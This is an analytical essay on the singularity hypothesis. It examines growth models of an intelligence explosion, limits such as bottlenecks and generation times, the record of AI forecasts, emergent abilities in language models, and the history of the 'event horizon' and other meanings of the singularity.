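*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) develops several of these doubts with better data. Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, disputes the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He considers the claim extraordinary and thinks its defenders have not provided the extraordinary evidence it needs.

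Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis with the example of Alan Turing, whose design ability was slightly above average but who designed a computer, while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad answers that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent but unable to design such machines.

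Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gives a more detailed model in which intelligence, I, grows at a rate equal to the design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the difficulty of further improvement. If effort is proportional to I and difficulty stays constant, growth is exponential. Bostrom also considers a case where difficulty falls as 1/I, which makes growth proportional to I², or e = 1. According to Thorstad, intelligence in this case doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

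Bostrom justified the falling difficulty by supposing that AI had doubled in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort. But Thorstad shows that the research needed to keep Moore's law going rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Progress has become harder in other fields too. In the United States, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s.

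This is strong evidence that ideas get harder to find, but whether that difficulty prevents an explosion depends on how fast the supply of researchers grows. Chips doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, so an eighteenfold rise in research means each doubling needed about 14 percent more research than the last. If machines do the research and each doubling of computing power doubles their number, the research needed for each doubling still grows by only 14 percent, so each doubling takes 57 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes two years, computing power reaches infinity after about 4.7 years, compared with 4 years if the research needed stayed constant.

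If extra researchers mostly duplicate one another's work, so that twice as many get only 10 percent more done, each doubling takes longer than the last and there is no explosion. Ord derives the general rule e = λ − β from a standard economic model of research, where λ measures how much extra researchers add (it is 1 if twice as many do twice as much) and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Diminishing returns of the kind Thorstad documents rule out a blow-up only when β is at least as large as λ.

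Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If machines can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the rest, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. The calculation about chips omits this limit because it rests on the assumption that adding researchers is enough. New chips also require mines, factories and electricity, and a delay in any of these holds up the rest. Thorstad adds that the transistors in the best circuits are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.

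Finally, he argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains.

Ord shows that the chess result depends on the scale. Elo ratings are based on the logarithm of a player's odds of winning, so a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, and a lead of 800 means a hundred to one. If a program gains 400 points every few years, its rating grows linearly and its odds grow exponentially, and nothing about chess makes either one the true measure. Thorstad had challenged his opponents to supply a measure of intelligence that shows consistent exponential growth. One candidate is the time horizon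 used by the research group METR, the length of the computer tasks that AI systems can complete. Ord reports that it has grown exponentially or faster in recent years.

He does not think it settles the matter, because even an infinite time horizon would only mean that a system never fails at the kind of tasks METR tests. When a machine stops making mistakes, the average time between them becomes infinite, but its score on the same tasks only rises to 100 percent. A plot of the average time would therefore show a singularity when the machine had only become reliable.

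Part of the disagreement is about how much the hypothesis claims. *Rebooting the Singularity*, a defence against recent philosophical criticism, defines it less demandingly than Thorstad does, as a period of rapid technological progress after AI systems become able to contribute to AI research. That could happen without a blow-up or a machine a thousand times as intelligent as a human. Ord gives the example of AI that speeds up research tenfold and then no further, which would bring a decade of progress every year without changing the shape of the curve. Thorstad's evidence counts heavily against growth that stays explosive over many orders of magnitude, but much less against a tenfold speed-up.

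### How long each cycle takes

The equations so far treat improvement as continuous, but AI systems come in versions. Each version has to be designed, trained and tested before it can help with the next. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time, and proves that it determines whether a blow-up is possible.

If the generation time never falls below some minimum, only finitely many generations fit into any period. Each adds a finite amount, so ability stays finite no matter how large the improvements are. For example, if ability starts at 2 and each generation takes six months and squares it, the series runs 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and reaches a 309-digit number after five years, but it never becomes infinite. Ability that grows by only one unit per generation becomes infinite in a finite time if each generation takes half as long as the last.

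Ord's theorem states two conditions, and a blow-up needs both of them:

- The generation times must add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period.
- The improvements must add up to infinity.

Very large improvements cannot make up for generation times that shrink too slowly, which makes the four-year series much less believable. If each doubling requires one new generation, the tenth generation has to design, train and test its successor in about a day and a half, and the twentieth in two minutes.

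Ord thinks it highly unlikely that anyone can bring generation times close to zero. An AI system can rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but he expects these gains to run out soon if the model at its core stays the same. A better method for training a model from scratch takes months to put into practice, and a new way of manufacturing chips can take decades. More's point about waiting for experiments also applies here, since a generation can't be shorter than the experiments it depends on.

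A minimum generation time still permits very fast growth. Suppose the doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, as in the four-year series, but no generation can take less than a month. After the fifth doubling, ability doubles every month, multiplying by 4,096 each year, instead of becoming infinite in year 4. Ord expects a similar pattern, in which growth starts as a slow exponential at the pace of human research, accelerates as machines take over the work, settles into a much faster exponential and finally levels off.

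People and machines already share the work of improving AI. Ord's examples include AI systems that write code for their successors and run experiments on how to train them. Others designed a more efficient way to multiply matrices, which is much of the work in running neural networks. Leading companies talk openly of handing over more and more of the process. These examples show that the loop exists, as Sullivan observed of chips in 1998, but they don't establish the value of e.

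Measuring faster growth would not show that a blow-up was coming, either, because that depends on the whole future course of the curve, and measurements cover only part of it. Ord points out that growth can be faster than exponential and still finite at every date. This would be the case if a system's ability grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next, 30 percent in the one after, and so on, though many economists would suspect a blow-up from those figures. Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, which would at least show whether the time per cycle was falling.

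### An explosion that people can predict

An intelligence explosion does not by itself make the future unpredictable. An equation for growth is a prediction, and growth of a million percent a year is no harder to calculate than growth of 1 percent. The equations concern only two of Bostrom's three claims, superintelligence and verticality.

In practice, nobody knows e. In the example with a first doubling of two years, an estimate of 0.1 puts the blow-up in year 30. If that estimate might be wrong by 0.1 in either direction, the blow-up could come as early as about year 15 or never happen. This uncertainty about whether and when an explosion will happen affects forecasts made long before any superhuman mind exists. Better ways to measure progress would reduce it.

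Knowing a machine's level of intelligence is sometimes enough to predict what it will do, but not always. If a chess program improved itself without limit and did nothing else, its moves would surprise every grandmaster, but a child could predict that it would win. For a machine that acts in the wider world, a forecaster would also need to know its aims.

Good himself predicted an intelligence explosion without claiming to know what would follow. He expected it to transform society "in an unimaginable way", in a passage reproduced in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*. In the abstract of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, he predicted that the first such machine would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry, which is a fair description of today's leading systems. Ultraintelligent machines would design the later ones, he wrote, "and who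 am I to guess what principles they will devise?" He stopped there because machines would be doing the designing, a reason that would apply equally if they took a century.

Solomonoff drew the opposite conclusion from a model that contains an infinity. He expected very intelligent machines to explain new technologies to people and to predict the results of social action better than anyone had before. But he thought no amount of intelligence could make such predictions fully reliable, because publishing a prediction can change what people do and make it false.

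Unpredictability does not require an intelligence explosion, either. In the story of the town that ran out of bread, nobody could foresee what the systems would do that week, though none of them had to improve during it.

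## Quantitative growth and unforeseen qualitative effects

People who measure a technology's growth can often estimate how much of it there will be in ten years without knowing how people will use it. Arguments about the singularity tend to mix up forecasts of amount with forecasts of use. Much of the evidence consists of curves for computing power, output or speed, but most people want to know how life will change.

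### Traffic jams and suburbs

Suppose 1,000 cars use a road in the morning rush hour, the road can carry 2,000 cars an hour, and traffic grows by 5 percent a year.

| Year | Cars in the rush hour | Wait for the last driver |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | none |
| 10 | 1,629 | none |
| 14 | 1,980 | none |
| 15 | 2,079 | 2 minutes |
| 20 | 2,653 | 20 minutes |
| 25 | 3,386 | 42 minutes |

Drivers on this road would see a new kind of event, a traffic jam, in year 15, after fourteen years in which more cars had made no difference. But anyone who knew the road's capacity could have worked out the year of the first jam from the number of cars.

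Suburbs are much harder to predict. Cars made it practical to live ten miles from work in a place without a railway station. But a forecaster can't tell from the number of cars whether people will want to live there, whether governments will build the roads, or whether shops will follow their customers out of town. The forecaster would first have to think to ask about suburbs, and would then need to know about house prices, family life and planning law. Suburbs also increased the number of cars, because families who moved there needed one and often two. An effect that a forecaster leaves out can therefore change the trend that the forecast was based on.

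In slides for a 2013 AI conference, Sandberg rated predictability as good within technological eras and "lousy" between them. Within an era, forecasters mostly know which quantities to measure.

### Kurzweil's definition

The best-known definition based on a curve is Ray Kurzweil's. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) describes a future period when technology changes so rapidly, and with such deep effects, that it transforms human life irreversibly. In *So what is the singularity?*, a dialogue explaining the book, Kurzweil (2005) says the period begins when technical progress is too fast for people with unenhanced intelligence to follow. He puts this in 2045 and expects the machine intelligence created that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005.

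These forecasts are extrapolations. Kurzweil holds that the rate of technical progress doubles every ten years. Ten doublings in a century multiply the rate by 1,024, so the 21st century should bring about a thousand times as much progress as the 20th. He estimates that progress in the 20th century equaled 20 years at the pace of 2000, so he expects about 20,000 years' worth in the 21st. He argues that most forecasters assume the current pace will continue and so expect only 100 years' worth.

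Kurzweil grants that nobody can reliably predict which company, product or technical standard will succeed. He compares technology to a gas, in which a single molecule's path is unpredictable but the behaviour of the whole is very regular. The comparison is reasonable for an aggregate measure such as computing power per dollar, where lucky and unlucky projects roughly cancel out.

Gases also show where this kind of forecasting stops working. If steam at ordinary pressure cools from 200 °C to just above 100 °C, it shrinks by about a fifth, much as the simple gas law predicts. With a little more cooling it turns into water and takes up about 1/1,600 of the space, which the simple gas law does not predict. Physicists know from repeated observation when steam condenses, but nobody has seen an earlier civilisation reach the point Kurzweil describes.

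His forecasts of particular effects needed assumptions that he could not draw from the curves. He expected cheap table-top machines to make almost any product on demand in the 2020s, and with three years of the decade left nobody sells one. He also thought that people would have to reverse-engineer the brain to understand the principles of intelligence, and he considered the mid-2020s a conservative date for effective models of the whole brain. Nobody has such models, and developers built today's leading AI systems without them. His date for human-level machines, the end of the 2020s, looks much better. The curve seems to have given him roughly the right date, though he expected people to build such machines in a different way.

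Vinge also used the growth of computing power to estimate when superhuman intelligence would arrive, but he did not trust extrapolations beyond that point. In his 1983 column, he wrote that "nothing makes the future of any species so unknowable as technical progress itself", and in 1987 he described a singularity as a place where extrapolation breaks down. Kurzweil and Vinge could accept the same data up to the arrival of superhuman minds and still disagree about whether the trend would mean anything once humans were no longer the main inventors.

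Some writers combine the two views. In *Nanofactories, Gang Wars, and “Feelies”* (*The Futurist*, 2006), Damien Broderick thought it reasonable to expect computers to improve a thousandfold in ten years, a millionfold in twenty and a billionfold in thirty. He predicted that people would solve most current problems, such as water shortages, and that well-fed, idle young men might form gangs. But he added that "strictly unforeseeable" changes would probably overwhelm the predictable dangers. If he was right, even accurate forecasts of computer improvement would be of little use for predicting how people would live.

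### Hall's growth modes

Hall tried to estimate future economic growth from earlier changes in its rate. His CV lists a talk called "The Economics of Singularity" at an AI conference in California in August 2011. He had already made an economic argument in his 2009 posts for the Foresight Institute.

He began with Hanson's study of economic history, which found two jumps in the growth rate of human output. Growth became about 250 times as fast with agriculture, and then about 60 times as fast again with the Industrial Revolution. Hanson guessed that another jump would fall in the same range. The world economy now doubles about every 15 years, so such a jump would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Hanson's own figure was a week to a month.

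Hall found this hard to believe. He thought that each jump had begun with a change in how people handled information, followed by a physical change that put the new knowledge to work:

| Change | What came first | Growth became faster by a factor of | What the change involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | cave pictures, tally marks, writing | about 250 | towns, food storage, more trade |
| Industry | printing and science | about 60 | machines that make machines |
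| The next one | computers and the internet | about 15 (Hall's guess) | minds that make minds |

From the 1700s the number of scientific papers doubled every 15 years, and the mature industrial economy later doubled at the same pace. Computers and the internet have doubling times of about a year, so by analogy the next economy would double in about a year. Hall reached the same figure from the factors by which the doubling time shortened at each jump. The second factor was about a quarter of the first, so he assumed the third would be a quarter of the second, which shortens the doubling time from 15 years to one. Economic growth would rise from roughly 5 percent a year to between 70 and 100 percent.

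Hall wanted the factors to shrink because constant factors lead to a finite-time singularity if every period lasts the same number of doublings. Under his rule, the factor after 15 would be about 4 and the next about 1, at which point growth would stop speeding up.

Hall fairly called his estimate "a shot in the dark", since he had only two earlier jumps to work from and could measure the growth of information before only one of them. Writing also appeared thousands of years after farming, so only the pictures and tally marks fit his pattern for agriculture.

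One cannot infer the contents of the table's last column from the growth rates. A hunter-gatherer who somehow learned that output would grow 250 times as fast might have expected more food and more people, but would have had no reason to expect granaries or landlords from that number. Hall explains towns by the fact that people who farmed no longer had to follow game, and so could build houses and store food. Someone who thought carefully about staying in one place might have foreseen granaries without knowing the growth rates. Hanson, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, writes that today's economy would bewilder a merchant from ancient Rome, just as Rome's would have bewildered someone from the Stone Age.

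A steep curve can also have less effect than people expect. In Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 1*, Hall uses the example of a business with computer-controlled lathes. Cheaper computers do not help it much if the lathes, floor space and electricity cost as much as before. Suppose that computers make up 20 percent of its costs and their price halves every year. After ten years they cost about a thousandth of what they did, but its total costs have fallen by only about a fifth.

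In another post for the Foresight Institute, Hall applied this caution to AI research. He imagined 30,000 researchers handing their jobs and salaries to 30,000 machines of equal ability, while hardware and software both improved at the pace of Moore's law. After ten years, the machines would do the work of about 5 billion people. Hall considered this an upper limit that bottlenecks would probably prevent the machines from reaching. His calculation estimates how much research the machines would do, but not what they would discover.

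### Effects that Hall's curves leave out

Hall thought that a product's performance figures could leave out the most important fact about it, which was whether it could build or extend itself. He called technologies that could do this "autogenous" and reserved the word "revolutionary" for them. *Foresight — with Peripheral Vision*, his essay from the late 2000s, discusses the satellite navigation units then on sale. They planned routes about as well as a good human navigator and would have astonished an AI researcher in the 1960s, but they were no help to anyone trying to build the next AI device. Two products could improve equally fast in price and performance even though only one was autogenous.

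He named biotechnology, software, robots that build robots, and desktop fabricators as candidates, along with "who knows how many others I haven't thought of". Once such a loop was established, he expected almost everything to change at the pace of Moore's law. His test is useful for deciding which technologies to watch, but not for predicting what they will lead to.

Hall discusses unforeseen effects most directly in Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 5*. He says that the future was always going to become more fantastic, and that people today could understand it only in vague generalities even if nobody ever built AI. If we graphed how knowledge and capabilities would have grown in a purely human future, he says, adding AI would give "exactly the same line" with earlier dates along the bottom. Vinge made a similar point about speed in 1993, when he expected developments once thought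 a million years away to happen within a century.

If Hall is right, how hard the future is to foresee depends on how much people will have learned by then, and machines only make that future arrive sooner. But his own point about bottlenecks counts against this. If research speeds up a hundredfold while factories take as long to build as before, people could have the mathematics of the year 2300 alongside the factories of 2040. A purely human history would be unlikely to produce that combination, so machines would change the course of development as well as its speed.

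The dates also affect how people live. When an industry takes sixty years to disappear, most of its workers can retire from it and their children can learn other trades. If it disappears in six years, nearly all of its workers lose their jobs in mid-career.

Hall allows one exception to his claim. He thinks that knowing how to build a formal system with common sense might revolutionise companies and governments, whether or not anyone built robots. A future in which people understood AI could therefore differ from one in which they did not, in ways his graph does not show.

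Hall (2013), in *Further Reflections on the Timescale of AI*, returned to timing by revising Solomonoff's 1985 model and its milestones. Solomonoff had been much more definite about quantities than about abilities. He used one fixed halving time for the cost of computing, but gave ranges of 1986 to 2035 for a general theory of problem solving and 1991 to 2045 for self-improving AI. Using his model, someone in 1985 could have estimated the price of a computer in 2020 without knowing whether it could improve itself.

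### Forecasts of AI since 2024

Recent AI forecasts do not fit the pattern one might expect, in which forecasters predict measurable quantities well and social effects badly. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

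| Quantity | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
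| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026, by Todd's count |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's but still too low. He gives two reasons. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He also had not fully appreciated that on a steady logarithmic curve a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as large a step as a rise from 10 to 20.

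Suppose a score starts at 2 percent and doubles every six months. It reaches 64 percent after two and a half years. Someone who sees only the first increase and expects the score to keep rising by two points every six months will predict 12 percent. Todd's second mistake is the one Kurzweil complained about. His first is harder to avoid, because forecasters must choose which trend to extend and the data may fit more than one.

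Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd says they were right. They predicted the economic effects better than the technical progress. They were right partly because the forecast was easy, since most large economies change little in 18 months. Hall's bottlenecks may be another reason, because companies need time to reorganise their work around a new tool.

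The largest error concerned a new ability, solving famous open problems in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve one, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have done so in September 2026, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of these problems, followed in November. Todd had given AI a 7 percent chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. He had not expected FrontierMath scores to rise so fast, and he suspected a larger gap than there turned out to be between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. Forecasters went wrong here partly because they expected a qualitative barrier that did not hold.

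Trends did give the approximate date of another new ability. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, people who extend lines on graphs had long predicted that AI would beat the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. The article reports a start-up founder's claim that his system had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. The trend had not shown how people would find out that AI had overtaken them. Large profits are an obvious sign, according to the article, but only in retrospect.

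### Smooth training curves and sudden abilities

Researchers can study this problem more precisely in language models, because they can train and test many models of different sizes. Developers first train such a model to predict the next piece of a text. Its average error on this task, called the loss, falls smoothly and predictably as they use more computing power, but its ability to do arithmetic or write programs may not improve as smoothly.

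*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a dispute about what happens. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if models perform at random up to a certain size and then do much better than chance. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that the sudden jump might come from how researchers score the answers. To see how, suppose an answer has ten parts and counts as correct only if every part is right:

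| Chance of getting each part right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

When researchers score only whole answers, they find that the models fail almost completely for a long time and then quickly become good. If they score the parts of each answer instead, they see steady improvement and could predict the jump. The change is still real for the people it affects, because an accountant, for example, can't use a total with nine correct digits out of ten.

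Developers have made such predictions before training a large model. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) recounts that OpenAI forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, using small models that needed only a thousandth of the computing power. Average performance improved smoothly with scale, although performance on individual problems sometimes got worse, much as Kurzweil's gas is more predictable than its molecules. The paper also cites research suggesting that some sudden changes are real breaks that occur when the loss falls to a certain level.

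No single formula fits every task. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that some abilities improve steadily with scale, others level off, and some decline. Researchers at New York University trained a neural network to predict a model's accuracy from its earlier scores and its errors on individual pieces of text. Across 66 tasks, the predictions were off by 1.99 percent on average, compared with 3.56 percent for a standard S-shaped curve. The method also worked on tasks that were not in the network's training data. This is good evidence that people can forecast an ability once they have a test for it and some early scores.

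Developers' later choices add uncertainty. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) explains that further training on instructions and human preferences can greatly change a model's performance, even when the computing power used for the first stage stays the same. Models trained with similar amounts of computing power can therefore differ widely in ability, which, like the spread of suburbs, depends partly on decisions not shown in the main curve.

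### Whether the break is real

These results may suggest that a change seems qualitative only because nobody measured the right quantity. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten objects that such a quantity is too easy to find afterwards. The commenter's example is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players. With the right choice of rating, research team and years, its progress would look like a straight line, even though almost everyone outside the team saw a sudden leap. The commenter argues that some such choice will always exist, so finding one does not show that anyone could have used it to predict the leap.

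This is a good objection to smooth curves drawn after the event, but it does not apply to OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4, because the company chose the test and made the prediction before it finished training the model. Forecasters who want to show that a change was predictable should do the same.

A real break would surprise even an observer who had measured everything relevant beforehand. In the ten-part example, small models already get some of the parts right, so a careful observer has advance warning. With a real break, every partial score would stay at chance until models reached the threshold. Researchers have not settled how often such breaks happen in language models.

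Before anyone can measure a change in society, somebody has to think of measuring it. Somebody in 1900 could have counted the houses beyond walking distance of a station, but would have had little reason to do so without first imagining a car-based suburb. Similarly, OpenAI could forecast a score on HumanEval because somebody had already written the test. When nobody has thought of an effect, there are no past scores to extend, and more accurate curves for other quantities may not help.

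Vinge's claim about prediction could therefore be partly right even if every measured curve stayed smooth. Machines that think of many more possibilities than people do might produce effects faster than anyone could name them and devise tests for them. Researchers could look for this by collecting forecasts each year and checking ten years later how many of the most important new technologies and social changes those forecasts had mentioned.

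## The event horizon as a limit on prediction

If new effects appear faster than anyone can think of them, forecasts will fail beyond some date. Writers on the singularity often compare that limit to the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary from within which no signal can escape. Many of them credit the comparison to Vinge, but his 1993 paper does not contain the phrase "event horizon", and in 1998 he explained why he preferred "singularity" to "horizon".

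### How Vinge came to get the credit

In his 1983 column, which Mindplex quotes, Vinge described the limit as "a stone wall set across any clear view of our future". By 1993 he was calling the wall opaque. He also used a black-hole comparison in 1983, but it was with the centre of the black hole, not its edge, the event horizon. He came closest to the event horizon image in 1998, when he spoke of a "prediction horizon".

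Kurzweil used the event horizon twice, for opposite purposes. In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*, More and Kurzweil (2002) discuss whether the singularity would be a wall or only a surge. Kurzweil said that a wall would require infinite change, and that nobody could see through it any more than through an event horizon, where he believed matter was infinitely dense. He preferred the surge. Kevin Kelly, the journalist who had interviewed Vinge in 1995, argued that a quantity growing exponentially always seems about to shoot up to infinity "just about now". In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) replied that the metaphor referred to the event horizon and had nothing to do with infinity. He now said that density at the horizon is not infinite, and that seeing past it is difficult but perhaps not impossible. He wrote that people could still use their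 intelligence to infer what was inside, and could make meaningful statements about the world after the singularity in the same way.

Yudkowsky (2007) sorted writers on the singularity into three schools, Accelerating Change, Intelligence Explosion and Event Horizon, and gave Vinge as the only advocate of the third. Each school has a moderate core claim and a strong one. The core claim of the Event Horizon school is that technology will soon improve on human intelligence, the source of all progress so far, and that the result will be far weirder than most science fiction. The strong claim is that this future is "absolutely unpredictable". Yudkowsky thought that the three core claims supported each other, while the strong ones tended to conflict. He also called the event horizon the original meaning of "singularity". Vinge had made an equally strong claim to Kelly in 1995, but by 1998 he was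 defending a milder version.

The organisers of the 2009 Singularity Summit, an annual conference, included "event horizon" in their definition of the singularity. *Singing the Singularity* (Treder, 2009) quotes them as saying that present models of the future "may cease to give reliable answers" beyond it. Their wording is close to Vinge's 1987 wording because it allows for better models.

The *FAI FAQ draft*, an introduction to the singularity for a planned guide to "friendly" AI, falsely credits Vinge's 1993 paper with the phrase "event horizon", in quotation marks. A reader pointed out that the paper mentions neither event horizons nor black holes. The reader had found the black-hole comparison on Wikipedia, which cited a Singularity Institute page that gave no source. Another reader objected that the draft confused the horizon with the singularity. Science 2.0 remarks that physicists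 once confused the two as well.

The image has a further weakness. An event horizon blocks signals, but no signals reach us from any part of the future. Forecasters have always reasoned from what they already know, and physicists reason about the inside of a black hole in much the same way. The future after a singularity would be unusually hard to predict only if that reasoning failed. The centre of the black hole, which Vinge chose in 1983, is the better comparison for such a failure.

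### Vinge's reasons for keeping "singularity"

In the 1998 mailing-list debate among Finney and colleagues, Michael Lorrey proposed that the singularity was "the horizon of any man's vision of the future". He also used the phrase "event horizon", but he was describing an ordinary horizon, which recedes as a traveller approaches. Vinge agreed that a person who became greater than human would see it that way, but he kept his own term.

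One was the size of the change. The word "horizon" reminded him of earlier technological changes, which people had been flexible enough to absorb. He expected this one to be greater in kind, although he conceded that people with enhanced minds might adapt to it easily.

Vinge also thought the word "horizon" raised a problem of personal identity. It implies a traveller who is the same person before and after the journey, and he doubted that there would be one. Engineers were designing distributed systems whose parts constantly formed and dissolved. He imagined such a system in which some of the parts had human intelligence or more, and found it hard to describe the result as "us" moving along to better things. He did see one advantage in the word, because it implied continuing change.

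The point about identity makes it less reassuring that the horizon recedes as we approach it. If nobody who makes a forecast in one decade exists as the same person in the next, none of those forecasters will be there to see later events become predictable. But the point has little to do with how predictable the future is. Companies merge and split all the time, and people can still predict a good deal of what they do.

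### A fixed date or a moving one

Lorrey argued that faster progress would bring the limit of foresight closer, but that people would also grow more intelligent and see further, which would offset the effect. The singularity would therefore always lie in the future. In 2002, More similarly distinguished people who put the prediction horizon at a particular date, often around 2035, from those who expect it to move. On the second view, people see fewer years ahead as progress accelerates, but the date they can see to keeps getting later.

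Both can be true in a simple model where the pace of progress doubles every ten years and a forecaster can foresee as much progress as 20 years would bring at the pace of year 0.

| Year of the forecast | Years ahead, if ability stays the same | Date reached | Years ahead, if ability doubles every ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 20 | 4.3 | 24.3 | 12.5 |
| 40 | 1.2 | 41.2 | 12.5 |
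| 60 | 0.3 | 60.3 | 12.5 |

A forecaster whose ability stays the same never reaches a point where prediction becomes impossible, but by year 60 can predict less than four months ahead. The last column of the table is close to what Lorrey hopes for.

The result is different if growth reaches infinity in a finite time. On the curve 100/(100 − t), someone who can foresee one doubling can see to year 50 from year 0, to year 75 from year 50, and to year 95 from year 90. The horizon keeps moving but never reaches year 100. In this model, speed alone therefore sets a fixed limit on prediction only if there is a finite-time singularity, which few people believe in.

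More mentions another argument for a fixed date, that the arrival of superintelligence might break all the earlier rules at once. This is closer to Vinge's view and doesn't depend on any growth curve, but it requires that the old models all fail together and that nobody finds replacements soon afterwards.

Kelly objected to dates that people read off exponential curves. If something doubles every two years, a graph scaled to its current value shows half of the height appearing in the last two years, whether someone draws it in 1990 or in 2020. The curve therefore seems to turn upward near the present, whenever that is. Kurzweil accepted that an exponential looks the same everywhere but answered that its effects are not the same. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 to 20,000 nodes in a year, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, at the same rate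 of growth, the network went from 10 million to 20 million nodes, and the consequences were far greater. This is a good reason to expect large effects at some stage of growth, but not to think that nobody can foresee them.

### Who is unable to predict

Alexander Chislenko, another commentator Hanson invited in 1998, wanted to replace "singularity" with "Concept Horizon". He liked the term because it implied an observer, many possible points of entry and a position that nobody could determine exactly. He thought most people had already reached their singularity, since they had never tried to understand the trends changing the world. Lorrey likewise thought that some people in 1998 already could not understand the civilisation growing up around the internet.

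Both were right that a horizon depends on an observer, but their examples make the claim too easy to satisfy. Someone who can't predict the price of computers may never have looked into it. Vinge was writing about the most careful extrapolations anyone could make, particularly those of well-informed science-fiction writers.

At the other extreme, Kurzweil told More that someone would always be able to comprehend the changes, even if that someone was a leading-edge superintelligence. This may well be true, but it won't help people who lack such a mind. Treder quotes a definition from his own institute's encyclopedia that more usefully identifies the observers as "normal unenhanced humans", the same people Hall calls "mere humans". Lorrey expected those who fell several generations of software behind to become obsolete, though he thought they would still find niches to live in.

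### Sandberg's meanings

Sandberg had begun sorting out the meanings of "singularity" by 1998, when Damien Broderick described three that he had distinguished:

- The Transcension, in which people become something completely different and unknowable.
- The Inflexion Point, where progress stops accelerating and begins to slow.
- The Wall, or Prediction Horizon, a date after which people can't predict or understand much of what happens.

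Broderick noted that the Wall resembles the Transcension only because people don't know what lies behind it. A world could become unpredictable without anyone in it becoming godlike. Sandberg considered the Transcension the most dangerous idea of the three, because people used it to end discussions by saying that nobody could predict anything.

His later survey has the longer list:

| Meaning | What it refers to | Some proponents |
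|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | exponential or faster growth of technology | Kurzweil, Smart |
| Self-improving technology | better technology that speeds up the next improvement | Flake |
| Intelligence explosion | smarter systems that make themselves smarter still | Good, Yudkowsky |
| Emergence of superintelligence | the creation of minds smarter than human | Singularity Institute |
| Prediction horizon | a future that nobody can predict from present knowledge | Vinge |
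| Phase transition | a shift to new forms of organisation | Teilhard de Chardin, Turchin, Heylighen |
| Complexity disaster | a crisis caused by growing interconnection | Sornette, West |
| Inflexion point | the moment when growth begins to slow | Modis |
| Infinite progress | progress that becomes infinite in a finite time | few, if any |

Eight of these definitions describe events or processes in the world, which a well-placed observer could in principle predict. Only the prediction horizon is defined by what somebody knows. Sandberg ties it to "our current limited knowledge and experience", so it could disappear as people learned more, even if nothing else about the future changed.

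Sandberg also describes a case in which most of the surprise comes from how people perceive the machine. Suppose a machine's intelligence rises by the same amount every year, but people barely notice differences far below the human level and are very sensitive to differences near it. Sandberg represents their impression of the machine as e^(a+bt), where a is its starting level, b is the yearly gain and t is the time. If b is 1, the machine seems 2.7 times as intelligent as it did the year before, and about 22,000 times as intelligent after ten years. Someone who judges it by conversation would see almost no change for a long time and then a sudden leap, even though a researcher who could measure its underlying intelligence would see a straight line.

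### Firms and markets

Damien Sullivan argued in the 1998 debate that superhuman intelligence had already arrived, and that the singularity had already happened or was under way. Firms make things that no single mind could grasp, and a chief executive's decisions draw on more preparatory thinking than any one person could do. Sullivan described the market as an ocean of minds that exchange knowledge through language, writing and prices. When enough people agreed to send somebody to the Moon, a huge organisation formed to do it, then dissolved when they stopped paying for it. Vinge had heard this argument before, at an AI conference in 1982, when a member of the audience told him that the version of the singularity in which people and machines form a superorganism had happened centuries ago.

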